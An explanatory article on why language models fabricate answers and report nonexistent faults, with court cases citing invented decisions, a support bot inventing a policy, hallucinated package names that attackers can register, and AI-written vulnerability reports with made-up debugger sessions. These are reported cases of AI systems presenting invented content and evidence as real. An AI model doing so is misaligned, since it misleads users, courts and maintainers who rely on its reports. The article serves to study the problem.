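# Why AI systems invent solutions and report problems that do not exist when they lack information

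## What counts as fabricating a solution or reporting a false problem?

A large language model is a program that produces text in response to a request. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models, as do many tools that write or check software. When a model lacks something it needs for a task, such as a fact, a file or a way to run a test, it sometimes produces a result that looks finished anyway. This behaviour has two main forms. Fabrication is content that a model presents as found, read, computed or done without any basis. A false positive is a report of a fault, finding or match that does not exist.

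Suppose a user asks a chatbot to summarise an attached sales report, but the upload failed and the model received only the request. The model replies with four paragraphs about rising revenue and weak demand in the north. Or suppose a programmer pastes in a short function that correctly returns the larger of two whole numbers, and asks where the bug is. The model replies that the comparison sign points the wrong way and supplies a "corrected" version, which returns the smaller number.

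Each request assumes that something exists, a report or a bug, and the honest reply is that it isn't there. *When Robots Should Say "I Don't Know"* (2025), a paper on robots that answer questions about their surroundings, lists such a "false presupposition" as a reason not to answer, on the grounds that any attempt at a response would produce a fabricated answer. That is true of a direct answer, but a reply can correct the assumption without fabricating anything.

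### The possible replies

The model can correctly tell the programmer that the function has no bug. It cannot give the user with the failed upload a correct summary, because it has not seen the report. It can instead abstain, offer a labelled guess, or fabricate. Abstaining includes declining to answer, saying that information is missing, and asking for the missing item, in this case a fresh upload. A labelled guess might be that sales reports usually break revenue down by region, along with a plain statement that the model has not seen this one.

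Researchers define abstention differently. *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the subject, defines it as refusal to answer, but also recognises a partial form in which the model declines and then offers a tentative answer. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) defines it more broadly as any response that refrains from directly answering, including caveats and partial answers. *Why language models hallucinate* (OpenAI, 2025) sorts replies into accurate responses, errors and abstentions, and counts a reply as an abstention only if the model does not guess. A wrong guess would then seem to count as an error even if the model labelled it as a guess. The label still matters a good deal to the user, because a confidently stated wrong response gives the reader no cue to check it, as *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (Kim, Gal and colleagues,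 2026) points out.

A model that refused every request would never fabricate, but nobody would use it, so practitioners test for unnecessary refusals as well as fabrication. *How do we evaluate a model's ability to express uncertainty* (hamel.dev, 2025) recommends a roughly equal mix of answerable and unanswerable questions, where a model passes only if it answers the answerable ones and refuses the rest. A request is generally unanswerable if the model cannot meet it correctly from what it has learned and what it has been given.

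### How a language model produces text

A model computes the probability that each token (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary comes next, given the text so far, including the user's request and anything the application has added. The software picks a token according to those probabilities, appends it to the text, and repeats the process until the reply ends. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), from the standards institute of the US Department of Commerce, describes the output as an approximation of the statistical distribution of the training data, and notes that the same prediction can yield accurate or inaccurate text. No separate step checks whether a sentence is true unless the application adds one.

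In the file example, the text so far contains a request for a summary but not the report itself. The model still generates a response, and paragraphs that read like a summary are likely to follow such a request.

Training sets these probabilities in stages. During pretraining, the model learns to predict the next piece of text in a huge corpus, and OpenAI notes that nothing in the corpus labels its statements as true or false. Post-training then changes how the model replies. Kirichenko and colleagues describe a typical sequence in which developers first train the model on example answers so that it follows instructions, then optimise it on human feedback and, more recently, on reasoning tasks whose results a program can verify. Post-training is the stage at which developers can most directly make a reply such as "I see no attachment" more likely than the invented summary.

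One way to decide when a model should abstain is to set a confidence threshold below which it does not answer. This works if the model is calibrated, meaning that its stated or implied confidence matches how often it is right. If a model attaches 70% confidence to a thousand answers and about 700 of them are correct, it is well calibrated at that level. Calibration does not require much knowledge. OpenAI gives the example of a small model that knows no Māori and can simply reply "I don't know" to a question in that language, whereas a model that knows some Māori has to determine how confident it should be in its answer.

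A threshold on confidence is not enough, however, because confidence is a poor measure of whether a query can be answered. In the code example, a model may assign a high probability to the comparison sign as the place of the bug *if there is one*, but that probability doesn't measure whether there is a bug. Wen and colleagues therefore score answerability separately. They write the decision to answer or abstain as a function of three scores between 0 and 1: the answerability of the query, *a(x)*; the model's confidence in its response, *c(x, y)*; and agreement with human values, *h*, which deals with harmful requests. If any score is 0, the system abstains fully. If all are 1, it returns the answer. For values in between, the designer chooses a rule.

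### Fabrication, error, repeated falsehood and lie

An answer is fabricated when the system has no basis for it, and such answers are usually false. A system that never read a sales report might still summarize it correctly by luck, and the summary would then pass a test that only compares it with an answer key. But it would still falsely imply that the system had read the report.

If the model receives the file but turns 3.1 million into 31 million, it has made an ordinary error rather than a fabrication, because it had a basis for its answer and used it badly. *Knowing What's Missing* (Jain and Garimella, 2025) draws on earlier work to make the same distinction, between a model that fails to use its context and a context that is insufficient. The line is not always clear. One example in the paper asks how much the band Metallica earned from its 2004 tour, and the source text reports that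 the band's 2004 earnings rose to $43.1 million thanks to the tour. On one run the model judged the text sufficient, but on another it judged the text insufficient because the figure might include other income. The dataset labels the text "sufficient", but the stricter reading is defensible.

A model can also repeat a falsehood from its training data, such as a popular myth about the brain. *How to Catch an AI Liar* (2023) calls these "imitative falsehoods". Unlike the invented sales figures, these have a source of sorts. The two are hard to tell apart from outside the model. *Alignment for Honesty* (2023) offers only the hypothesis that when a widely used model gets a general-knowledge question wrong, it has more likely made something up than learned a false belief.

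Lying requires more than either. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025), a test of honesty in language models, defines a lie as a statement that the speaker knows or believes to be false and intends the receiver to accept as true. Applying this definition to a model means deciding what the model believes, and *Truthful AI* (2021) considered it unclear what beliefs, if any, could be ascribed to systems of the time such as GPT-3. *The MASK Benchmark* treats whatever a model states consistently as its belief. *Truthful AI* sketches a different approach, which compares many similar situations where the facts and prior knowledge vary. A falsehood counts as a lie if, across those situations, what the speaker says depends closely on what benefits the speaker and hardly at all on the facts. The invented summary meets at least part of this test, since it would read much the same whatever the file contained.

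OpenAI's Model Spec (2025), which sets out how the company's models should behave, counts it as lying by omission to deliberately withhold information that would materially change the user's understanding. A summary that doesn't mention the failed upload withholds such information. Whether it does so deliberately depends on whether the model registers that it is inventing the content. That is an empirical question, and the word "fabrication" does not presuppose an answer.

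### "Hallucination" and "confabulation"

Researchers do not agree on what "hallucination", the usual term for these errors, means. In research on automatic summarising, it meant content inconsistent with the source document. OpenAI uses it for plausible but false statements. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) extends the term to any inaccurate internal model of the world that shows up in the output, which includes contradicting a database or a source text. The review *AI Hallucinations* (2024) found little agreement on what characterises it. Kim and colleagues audited 91 text-based papers with "hallucination" in the title and found that only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error.

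"Confabulation", a clinical term for false accounts that fill gaps in memory without intent to deceive, is also used inconsistently. NIST adopts it for confidently stated false content and treats "hallucinations" and "fabrications" as colloquial synonyms. *Confabulation* (2024) reports that some writers prefer the word because it signals that the output is *not* a fabrication in the sense of a malicious invention. Kim and colleagues give it a much narrower, testable meaning. They rephrase a question and vary the settings for choosing tokens, without adding information. They call the original mistake a "semantic illusion" if some version produces the correct answer, and a confabulation if every version produces a confident wrong answer, in which case the knowledge is probably absent or inaccessible.

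"Hallucination" still works as the broad word for a confident false statement by a model, and fabrication is one kind of hallucination. Some commenters told NIST that both words attribute human characteristics to machines. Fabrication, as defined above, does not imply a motive.

### Four kinds of missing information

An honest reply depends on what information the model lacks. The model may never have learned a fact, such as the name of a village's mayor in 1932 or the result of an election held after the training data ended. A question about such a fact reads exactly like one the model could answer, so nothing in the request shows that the information is missing. The model can say that it does not know, or look the fact up if it has a search tool.

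In other cases the user never supplied an input. The failed upload is one example. In another, from Kirichenko and colleagues, a dog's owner says the prescription is 5 mg/kg of prednisone and asks how much to give the dog. The right dose depends on the dog's weight, which the owner left out, so the natural reply is to ask for it. *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (2026) distinguishes such underspecified requests, which have a clear meaning but lack the facts of the case, from ambiguous ones, which can be read in several ways. Missing facts are easier to overlook because the competing readings of an ambiguous request are there in its wording. In a long conversation, an assumption the model makes early shapes every later turn and may surface only in the final answer, if at all.

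A problem may also have no solution. Nobody can name the largest prime number or find the bug in correct code, and no further information from the user would help. The honest reply is to say so, and that can be a full answer. Some problems could be classed either as unsolvable or as missing an input. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) contains a problem that asks for the value of [(1 ⊗ 2) ⊗ 3] − [1 ⊗ (2 ⊗ 3)] without defining the operation ⊗. As written, it has no determinate answer, though whoever set it could supply the definition. The paper shows a model correctly abstaining on this problem. It also shows a model working through the payments in another unanswerable problem, about the saving from buying an appliance through a television offer, and ending with a boxed "6".

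Lastly, the model may lack a tool or the result that a tool would have produced. For example, a user may ask it to run a test suite where it cannot execute code, or ask a robot what is inside a closed cupboard. *When Robots Should Say "I Don't Know"* includes questions like the second, which require physical interaction such as opening a container. Both questions have answers, but finding them requires an action that nobody has taken. If the model invents a test result, it therefore makes a false claim about an event (that the tests ran and passed) as well as about the code.

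These kinds overlap with other classifications. Kirichenko and colleagues distinguish six scenarios for abstention, including outdated knowledge, false premises, underspecified context, and subjective questions, which are difficult because people's views differ. They describe the list as neither exhaustive nor mutually exclusive.

### True and false reports of a fault

When a model is asked to look for faults, there are four possible outcomes, depending on whether a fault exists and whether the model reports one. The table uses invented numbers for a model that has checked 100 functions, 10 of which contain a bug.

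| | Model reports a fault | Model reports no fault |
|---|---|---|
| **Fault is real** | True positive: 8 | False negative (missed fault): 2 |
| **Fault is absent** | False positive (wrong alarm): 18 | True negative: 72 |

Precision is the share of reported faults that are real, here 8 of 26, or about 31%. The false-alarm rate is the share of sound items in which the model reports a fault, here 18 of 90, or 20%. Recall is the share of real faults that the model finds, here 8 of 10, or 80%.

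Precision can fall sharply while the false-alarm rate stays the same, because precision also depends on how common real faults are. Suppose the same model checks 1,000 functions, of which 10 contain a bug, with the same recall and false-alarm rate as before. It still finds 8 bugs but now raises 198 false alarms, so precision falls to about 4%. If every function is correct, any bug report is wrong and precision is zero. A test containing only faulty code cannot reveal false alarms about correct code, and a model that reported a bug in every function would have perfect recall on it.

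A false positive is not always a fabrication. The model in the opening example could see the whole function and may have misjudged the comparison. It would also have fabricated evidence if it had claimed to have run the function and seen it fail, or if it had quoted a line that isn't in the code. Jain and Garimella warn that a model asked what a text lacks may also report gaps that do not exist.

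The labels in the table depend on which verdict a test treats as "positive". If a system that certifies correct homework treats "correct" as positive, its developers would record the rejection of a sound proof as a false negative, even though the system has reported a problem that does not exist. When a model judges correct work to be faulty, researchers also call the mistake overcorrection.

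## What have lawyers, developers and other users reported?

Many of the best-documented fabrications come from the courts. Anyone with access to a law library can look up the earlier decisions that lawyers cite, and when one does not exist, the judge often records how it got into the filing. Maintainers of open-source software have a comparable record of false positives, because they have to investigate the security faults that strangers report to them.

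### Invented court decisions

*Mata v. Avianca*, in a federal court in New York, was the first widely known case in which an AI system invented court decisions. A man was suing the airline over an injury, and his lawyers had to oppose a motion to dismiss the claim. Their research subscription gave them limited access to federal decisions, so they used ChatGPT to look for ones that supported their side. It supplied at least six that did not exist, including *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, with quotations and internal citations.

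When the opposing lawyers and the court questioned these cases, the lawyers stood by them and filed supposed copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also generated and which contained more false citations. A request for the text of an opinion assumes that the opinion exists, just as a request to find the bug assumes that there is one. In June 2023 the judge imposed a $5,000 penalty on the two lawyers and their firm, and ordered them to write to their client and to every judge whose name appeared on an invented opinion. *AI Hallucination Cases*, a public database maintained by the researcher Damien Charlotin, reports that the judge penalised them for standing by the cases as well as for the original mistake.

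A more recent case involved invented testimony. A defence lawyer in New Mexico used ChatGPT to summarise a trial while appealing against his client's murder conviction. He told the state's supreme court that he had given it a computer-generated transcript and other case materials, and had presumed it would produce "a bulletproof summary". The brief he filed contained testimony from witnesses who did not exist, apparently including statements that the gunman wore dark pants and a white shirt. In September 2026 the court fined him $5,000, held him in contempt and said it would refer him to a disciplinary board. It is unclear from the Reuters account, published in The Jerusalem Post as *New Mexico court fines lawyer for ChatGPT use in murder conviction appeal*, whether ChatGPT received and processed the whole transcript. If it did, the model invented testimony despite having the transcript.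 If part of the file never reached it, the case resembles the failed upload of the sales report.

False citations can harm a lawyer's client more than the lawyer. In *Flycatcher v. Affable Avenue*, a trademark dispute in New York, 14 of the 60 cases in a defence lawyer's brief did not exist. He had found cases through an internet search and put the brief through three rounds of AI review, but never checked the citations himself. His response to the court's first order on the matter and a later reply brief each contained another false citation. National Law Review's *From Hallucination to Sanctions* (2026) reports that the judge entered a default judgment, so his client lost without a trial. In October 2026 she also ordered him to pay $38,877.59 in fees and costs.

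Courts have also issued invented material. A law clerk to a federal judge in Mississippi used a generative AI tool on a temporary restraining order, and the published order cited a non-existent appellate decision, quoted legislative text that was never enacted and attributed declarations to fictitious people. The judge called the errors "clerical". The law firm Dechert's newsletter *AI Hallucinations Take Center Stage* (2026) reports that the appeals court disagreed and reassigned the case in October 2026.

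### What the case counts measure

Charlotin had logged about 712 decisions by late December 2025, about 90% of them written that year, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). The total reached 1,455 on 17 May 2026 and 2,184 on 10 October. That is about five new entries a day between May and October, though courts may have issued some of those decisions earlier.

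Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data, analysed the October version and found 1,492 entries from the United States. People representing themselves were responsible for 885 of these and lawyers for 587. Entries involving US lawyers rose from 4 in 2023 to 14 in 2024 and 207 in 2025, and had already reached 361 in 2026. Among the lawyers' entries that give a sum of money, the median is $3,000 and the largest is a little over $110,000, although these figures mix penalties with the other side's legal fees.

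Other counts have risen too. By 4 November 2026, the company Courtready had found 284 Canadian decisions that mention problematic use of AI, including 230 that involved citations to nonexistent decisions. Droit-inc's *Jurisprudence inventée par l'IA* (2026) reports that people representing themselves were involved in 83% of the decisions in a closely related sample, and that 77% of those proceedings ended in a warning or no recorded sanction. In the United Kingdom, Lee's *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026) reached 100 suspected and confirmed cases in October.

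We can't tell from these numbers whether models are inventing more cases than before, because nobody knows how many filings lawyers and litigants prepared with AI. The count would rise if more people used chatbots for legal work, or if opponents checked citations more carefully, even while the models improved. It also leaves out the times a chatbot finds the right precedent or replies that it found none, and the times a lawyer deletes an invented case before filing, because no judge writes a decision about them. Charlotin includes only cases in which a court discussed the matter more than in passing, so he does not count invented citations that nobody noticed.

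The records are also a poor guide to which tools invent the most. Vaquill found a named tool in only 117 of the 587 entries for US lawyers. About 57 of those mention ChatGPT or a GPT model, which may only reflect how many people use them. Roughly 30 to 40 name a product sold to lawyers.

To estimate how often a tool hallucinates, researchers have to ask it a fixed set of questions and check every answer. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article by Magesh and colleagues that did this for legal research tools and found hallucination rates of 17% to 33%. Those tools retrieve documents from a legal database before they answer, so access to the law may have reduced hallucinations but did not eliminate them. The article does not describe today's products, and its rates apply to its own test questions, which may not resemble a lawyer's ordinary work.

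### Consultancy reports

Consultants also rely on references that few readers look up. In October 2025 Deloitte's Australian firm agreed to refund part of its fee of about A$440,000 for a government report on the automated system that penalises welfare recipients. An academic had noticed that the report cited nonexistent works and included an invented quotation from a court judgment. In a corrected version, Deloitte disclosed that it had used a GPT-4o model. Page (2026), in *KPMG's AI report turns into a demo of AI hallucinations*, recalled the refund when KPMG had similar problems.

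That firm was KPMG, which published a report in October 2025 on how companies around the world use "agentic AI", meaning systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. The report's short case studies from different countries had 45 citations. GPTZero's *Chasing the Hallucinations* examined them in June 2026 and found that only five pointed accurately to a real source. Another 28 had a paraphrased title or some other false component but probably referred to something real. The other 12 were too vague to trace.

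Readers can often still find a source when its title is wrong, but the case studies had more serious errors. Of the 33 sources that GPTZero could identify, 14 did not support the claim attached to them and 7 supported it only in part. The report described the East Japan Railway Company as using AI agents to recommend travel and predict disruption, and cited a 2019 press release that does not mention AI. It also made a claim about AI agents at the Dutch telecoms company KPN, but the "agents" in the cited source were human staff. It gave the impression that an Austrian electricity supplier was running household energy systems with AI agents, when the press release was about the supplier's venture capital arm investing in a Swedish start-up.

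These errors have a pattern. Somebody apparently wanted an example of agentic AI from each country, but the sources contained none for several countries. GPTZero suggests that an AI research tool "over-complied" with a request for examples, which would mean that the case studies answered a question with a false premise. This explanation is plausible but unproven. GPTZero has a commercial interest in such findings because it sells software that detects AI-written text and false citations, and AI Incident Database's *Incident 1563* (2026) notes that the AI system and the extent of its use remain unconfirmed. One of the citations that failed GPTZero's check seems to have had its footnote two paragraphs too late, a mistake that a person could easily make.

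The factual errors themselves are better established. The *Financial Times* verified them, according to The Decoder's *KPMG fabricated AI case studies in a report designed to sell clients*, and UBS, the UK's National Health Service, Swiss Federal Railways and Transport for London disputed what the report said about them. KPMG withdrew the report, according to The Next Web's *KPMG pulled its AI report after UBS, the NHS, and others said*.

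### A support bot's invented policy

In April 2025, the code editor Cursor was logging users out when they switched computers. One user wrote to customer support, and a bot named "Sam" replied that a subscription covered only one device as a security measure. Cursor had no such policy. Users shared the reply on Reddit and Hacker News, and some said they were cancelling their subscriptions.

Michael Truell, one of the company's founders, apologised on Hacker News and said customers could use the editor on several machines. He traced the logouts to a change meant to make sessions more secure. Cursor refunded the user and said it would label AI-generated support emails.

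The bot apparently had no information about the fault. People probably believed that each subscription was limited to one device because such a rule would have explained exactly what the user was seeing. The reply would have been harmless if labelled as a guess, but it came from the company's own support address, so people took it as company policy.

### Invented software packages

Programmers routinely install packages, which are bundles of code that other people have published in public registries, and models that write code often recommend them. If a recommended package does not exist, the installation usually fails. But an attacker who knows which names models tend to invent can publish malicious code under one of those names and wait for someone to install it on a model's recommendation.

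Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2024), in *We Have a Package for You!*, measured how often models name software packages that do not exist. They gave 16 models programming tasks in Python and JavaScript, some based on questions from the programming forum Stack Overflow and others on descriptions of popular packages. They extracted the package names from the resulting 576,000 code samples and compared them with lists of the packages in the two languages' main registries.

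On average, commercial models invented at least 5.2% of the packages they named, and openly available models 21.7%. Together, the models invented 205,474 different names. The researchers also reran 500 prompts that had led to an invented package, ten times each. In 43% of cases the same false name appeared in all ten runs, and in 39% it never appeared again. The repeated names are dangerous because an attacker can discover them by asking the same questions.

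The researchers counted real packages as well as invented ones, so their figures give a rate of invention, which the court cases do not. They tested models from 2023 and early 2024, such as GPT-4 and Code Llama. Invented names were common and partly predictable in those models, but the figures don't measure how often current models produce them.

### False vulnerability reports at curl

curl is a free program for transferring data over the internet. Its developers estimate that there are about thirty billion installations, as Stenberg (2026), in *The pressure*, notes. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the project, has written about its security reports for years, which makes curl the fullest public record of false positives from AI.

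In 2019 the project began paying for reports of vulnerabilities, which are faults that an attacker could exploit. By July 2025 this "bug bounty" had paid out more than $90,000 for 81 genuine vulnerabilities. It did not cover ordinary bugs, which only make the program misbehave, so anyone hoping for money had a reason to present a finding as a vulnerability.

Some of the AI-written reports described problems that did not exist. The slides for *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (Stenberg, 2026) discuss one that claimed a fault in a function that did not exist in curl. The report included a session from gdb, a debugger that lets a programmer run a program step by step and inspect its memory, but nobody had run that session. The crash had not happened, and the values shown for the processor's registers were made up.

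Such reports take much longer to reject than to produce. Stenberg (2025) estimated in *Death by a thousand slops* that each submission occupied three or four members of a seven-person security team for half an hour to three hours each. That is 1.5 to 12 hours of work per report. The team had received eight in the previous week, and some members had only about three hours a week for curl.

About 20% of the submissions in the first half of 2025 were "AI slop", Stenberg's term for worthless AI-generated reports. Only about 5% had turned out to be genuine vulnerabilities, down from around 15% in 2024. The obvious AI slop cannot explain the whole drop, because even without it, genuine vulnerabilities would have made up only about 6% of submissions. Stenberg wrote that "human slop" had increased too, though he often suspected that an AI had helped with those reports as well.

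curl tried several remedies. According to the Linux news site LWN, Stenberg added a question to the submission form that asked whether the reporter had used AI, which worked for three or four reports before people stopped admitting it. He banned offenders, but they could open a new account the next day. Public ridicule worked to some degree, but not well enough.

In January 2026, curl received seven reports within sixteen hours. Some identified real bugs, but none identified a vulnerability. By then the project had received 20 submissions that year. ITPro's *A torrent of AI slop submissions forced an open source project to scrap its bounty* (2026) reported Stenberg's announcement that curl would stop paying for reports to "remove the incentive for people to submit crap". The bounty ended on 31 January.

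Seth Larson, who handles security reports for several open-source projects, also complained in December 2024 about reports that look legitimate at first glance and so take time to refute. In his example, someone reported that urllib3, a Python library for making web requests, was insecure because it used SSLv2, an obsolete encryption protocol. The code mentioned SSLv2 only to disable it. Larson attributed the finding to "a tool" without saying what kind, so it may have come from an ordinary scanner that searches for suspicious words rather than from a language model. A language model can add a persuasive explanation to this kind of mistake.

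### The slop disappears

The reports then improved. curl had left HackerOne, the platform where it received them, when it ended the bounty, and it returned in March 2026. In April, Stenberg (2026) wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* that slop was no longer a problem. Reports were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate, nearly all of them written with AI, and the share of confirmed vulnerabilities was back at 15% or 16%. Many of the other reports identified real bugs. In one week that month, the team received seven reports and confirmed one. Several of the recent reports it had rejected stemmed from unclear documentation.

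By October the change looked lasting. Stenberg (2026) wrote in *ignore the slop*, "Since spring 2026 the slop reports are practically gone." In the preceding months curl had received hundreds of vulnerability reports, all involving AI to some extent. He described them as typically accurate but far too long. Many now came with a reproducer, a small program or set of steps that triggers the fault. Maintainers could run it and see what happened, whereas the old reports had offered an invented debugger session.

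Stenberg thinks this happened so quickly because the tools changed, not because the end of the bounty drove away people who had been sending in whatever a chatbot told them. When a reader asked what curl had changed, he replied on social media as bagder (2026), "we changed nothing, the tooling changed". The Swedish trade magazine Elektroniktidningen reported that he said much the same on LinkedIn, where maintainers of glibc, Vim and Node.js backed him up. He also pointed out that many of the projects with the same experience were not on HackerOne.

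That is fairly good evidence that better tools were the main cause, since curl's decision about its own bounty could hardly have improved the reports sent to Vim. However, the share of good reports curl receives depends on the tool and the submitter as well as the language model, so it doesn't measure the model alone. A newer model may invent fewer faults, but a tool built around the same model can also compile the code, attempt the attack and discard findings that fail. The submitter then decides which program to scan, which findings to believe and which to submit, and curl never sees the ones the submitter discards.

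curl's experience was also more extreme than the average. Rice (2026), in *The Vulnerability Apocalypse Is a Remediation Crisis*, gives figures for the whole of HackerOne, the company he co-founded. It received 46,947 submissions in March 2026, 76% more than a year earlier, and the share that were valid and exploitable held steady at roughly 25%. A collapse like curl's does not show up in that average.

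### Forty-five findings from one scanner

In late October 2026 curl joined OSS-Scanner, a service in which Anthropic, which develops Claude, scans important open-source projects for vulnerabilities. On 5 November curl received an automated email announcing 45 vulnerabilities, one of medium severity and 44 of low severity. No bounty hunter had selected the best findings, although Anthropic may have filtered the results before sending them. *curl on OSS-Scanner* (Stenberg, 2026) gives the curl team's initial verdicts.

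| Verdict of the curl team | Findings | Share of the 45 |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability | 5 | 11% |
| Real bug, but not a vulnerability | 36 | 80% |
| Not a bug | 3 | 7% |
| Completely wrong | 1 | 2% |

The scanner's precision depends on what counts as a correct finding. It was right 11% of the time if only vulnerabilities count, which is below curl's average for 2026, and in 41 cases out of 45 (91%) if any kind of fault counts. Earlier in the year, ordinary bugs had made up about 43% of the vulnerability reports that curl received, and 15% or 16% of reports in the spring were confirmed vulnerabilities. Together these figures suggest that only around 60% of the reports identified a real fault, although the two may not cover quite the same months. The other 40% were not necessarily invented, since they could include duplicates and reports of features that work as intended.

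In 2025 a typical bad report described a fault that did not exist. In this batch the usual mistake was to call a real but minor bug a vulnerability, when it posed no danger or too little for the team to consider it worth a security warning. Stenberg says this happens because AI tools are still bad at telling bugs from vulnerabilities, and he adds that human reporters are bad at it too.

curl had also recently raised its requirements for a low-severity vulnerability and now dismisses far-fetched cases that it might once have accepted. Some of the 36 could have passed under the old rules, so the 11% is not strictly comparable with earlier figures. The scanner had rated nearly everything as low severity, so its ratings were not wildly exaggerated.

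Overstatement still takes up maintainers' time. The maintainers spent days reaching their verdicts and had yet to fix eleven of the reported bugs when Stenberg wrote. Many of the problems were theoretical, meaning no user had run into them, and he said curl might reconsider taking part if the findings stayed this trivial. In his October slides he quotes an estimate from the security company Contrast Security for a much larger scan, in which an AI tool examined 1.8 million lines of code for $315 and returned 3,560 findings. Reviewing them at half an hour each would cost about $128,000 in labour, not including fixes.

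The one finding that was completely wrong had the issue backwards, much like the urllib3 report. The scanner recommended replacing a safe method that curl already used with an inferior one, which would have introduced the vulnerability it warned about.

The same worry applies to Sashiko, an AI system that comments on proposed changes to the Linux kernel's code. In *False positive identification rate*, part of an April 2026 discussion among LWN's readers, iabervon (2026) argued that developers will not always recognize a false positive, and that a convincing one could lead them to break working code. This challenges the usual view that false alarms only waste time because developers ignore comments they see are wrong. iabervon added that a reviewer that caught half of the existing bugs could still do net harm if its other comments induced enough new ones.

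Another reader, Paf, thought this overblown. He had used Sashiko himself and had not yet seen it be wrong when it firmly said something was a bug. He found its tentative comments less reliable, though they often pointed to code that was hard to read. Neither reader gave counts, so their disagreement does not show how often Sashiko raises false alarms.

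## Why does learning to predict text lead to invented answers?

Models invent answers partly because of pretraining, the stage at which they learn to predict text. A model can predict text well and still generate false statements. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) illustrates this with a sentence about a woman who had a tuna sandwich at a particular café last Tuesday. A phone keyboard that suggests "sandwich" after "tuna" predicts well, whether or not she had one. The model behind the keyboard can also generate whole sentences by following its own suggestions. If it predicts well, it will produce sentences about people's lunches roughly as often as people write them. It has no way to determine who ate what, so nearly all of those sentences will be false.

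Kalai and Vempala proved a lower limit on how often such a model hallucinates. In 2025, they and two colleagues published a more general result in the OpenAI paper "Why Language Models Hallucinate". The newer result accounts for prompts and for models that can reply "I don't know", and it covers other errors besides invented facts. Its central idea is that generating valid text is at least as hard as recognising it.

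### From recognising valid answers to generating them

In what OpenAI calls the "Is-It-Valid" problem, each item is a question with a proposed answer, and the task is to mark the answer valid or invalid. Half of the items come from the training data, which is assumed to be free of errors. The other half pair a question with a wrong answer picked at random from all the plausible wrong answers. Someone who tossed a coin for each item would get half of them wrong.

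Any language model can take this test, because it assigns a probability to every possible answer. We mark an answer valid if the model gives it a probability above some threshold, and invalid otherwise. The theorem relates the model's mistakes on the test to the errors it generates:

*err* ≥ 2*m* − *k*/*K* − *δ*

- *err* is the probability that the pretrained model generates an error, for prompts that arrive in the same proportions as in training.
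- *m* is the share of test items that the model marks wrongly.
- *k* is the largest number of valid responses to any one prompt, and *K* is the smallest number of plausible errors for any one prompt. The threshold for marking a response valid is 1/*K*.
- *δ* is a measure of miscalibration. It is the difference between how often the model generates a response that it rates above the threshold and how often such responses occur in the distribution behind the training data.

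The model can fail the test in the proof by marking a wrong answer as valid, which it does only if it gives that answer a probability above 1/*K*. The test spreads half its weight over at least *K* wrong answers to the same question, so this one has a weight of at most 1/(2*K*). The model therefore generates the wrong answer at least twice as often as the test presents it.

The model can also mark a valid answer as invalid because it gave that answer a low probability. If such answers make up 30% of the training distribution, they make up 15% of the test, since only half the test items are valid. A calibrated model must also generate low-probability answers 30% of the time. Few of these can be valid, because each question has at most *k* valid answers, each with a probability of at most 1/*K*. Nearly all of the 30% must therefore be errors, which is again twice the model's failure rate on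 the test. Adding the two cases and subtracting *k*/*K* and *δ* to allow for the approximations gives the theorem.

For example, suppose the model has never seen a certain person's birthday, must name a date, and gives all 365 dates the same probability. That probability, 1/365, is just below the threshold of 1/364, so the model marks every date invalid, including the right one. It gets only the valid half of the test wrong, so *m* is one half. With *k* = 1, *K* = 364 and *δ* = 0, the theorem gives an error rate of at least 1 − 1/364, or 99.7%. The true rate is 364/365, also about 99.7%.

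### Why pretraining produces calibrated models

The theorem is weak if *δ* is large, so the argument depends on pretrained models being calibrated. OpenAI expects them to be, because of their training objective. Pretraining adjusts a model to reduce its cross-entropy loss, which is the average of −log(probability) over the training text. This loss is higher when the model gives a low probability to that text.

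If a model generates its high-probability responses more often than they occur in the data, scaling all their probabilities down by a common factor and raising the others to compensate would reduce the loss. OpenAI shows that the loss changes at a rate of exactly *δ* under this scaling. If *δ* is not close to zero, training can still easily reduce the loss, provided that the model is flexible enough to make this adjustment.

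This is a weak form of calibration, since it concerns only one threshold. A model that knew no language could achieve it by giving every string of text the same probability. There is also some direct evidence that pretrained models are calibrated. On a multiple-choice exam, the probabilities GPT-4 assigned to its answers matched its accuracy closely after pretraining and less closely after reinforcement learning. However, Kalai and Vempala point out that their result requires calibration of freely generated statements, which is different from calibration on an exam.

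OpenAI does not think the root cause of invented answers is that models write one word at a time. According to this popular explanation, once a model has written "Adam Kalai was born on", it has to supply a date. But the theorem would apply equally to a model that composed its entire reply at once, because any set of probabilities for whole documents can be rewritten as probabilities for the next word. Writing word by word may still add errors in practice, because a model can do only a limited amount of computation before it commits to an opening.

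### Facts that appear only once

A person's name doesn't reveal her birthday, so a model that hasn't seen the date in training can only guess. OpenAI calls such facts "arbitrary". The model's error rate on them depends on how many are missing from its training data, and statisticians can estimate that number from the data itself.

Suppose a birdwatcher has recorded 1,000 birds, and 200 of them belong to species that appear only once in her notebook. The chance that the next bird belongs to a new species is then about 20%. We can see why by covering up one entry and comparing it with the rest. Its species looks new exactly when it appears nowhere else in the notebook, which is true of 200 entries in 1,000. This is the Good–Turing estimate, which Alan Turing devised and I. J. Good published in 1953. It estimates the "missing mass", which *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes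 hallucinations* (*Nature*, 2026) defines as the probability that a new example would not be in the training sample.

OpenAI applies the estimate to questions and answers. The singleton rate, *sr*, is the number of questions answered exactly once in the training data, divided by the number of training examples, *N*. "I don't know" does not count as an answer.

Suppose the training data contain 100 million mentions of people's birthdays, and 20 million people have their birthday mentioned only once, which makes the singleton rate 20%. About 20% of new birthday questions from the same source would then be about people whose birthdays the model never saw. If it guesses, it will be right about once in 365 attempts, so it will get just under 20% of all the questions wrong.

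These errors occur on questions about people who do not appear at all. The model may have memorised the birthdays of all 20 million people who appear once, but their number indicates how often questions will be about people who do not appear.

The exact result, which holds with a probability of at least 99%, has some correction terms:

*err* ≥ *sr* − 2/*K* − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − *δ*

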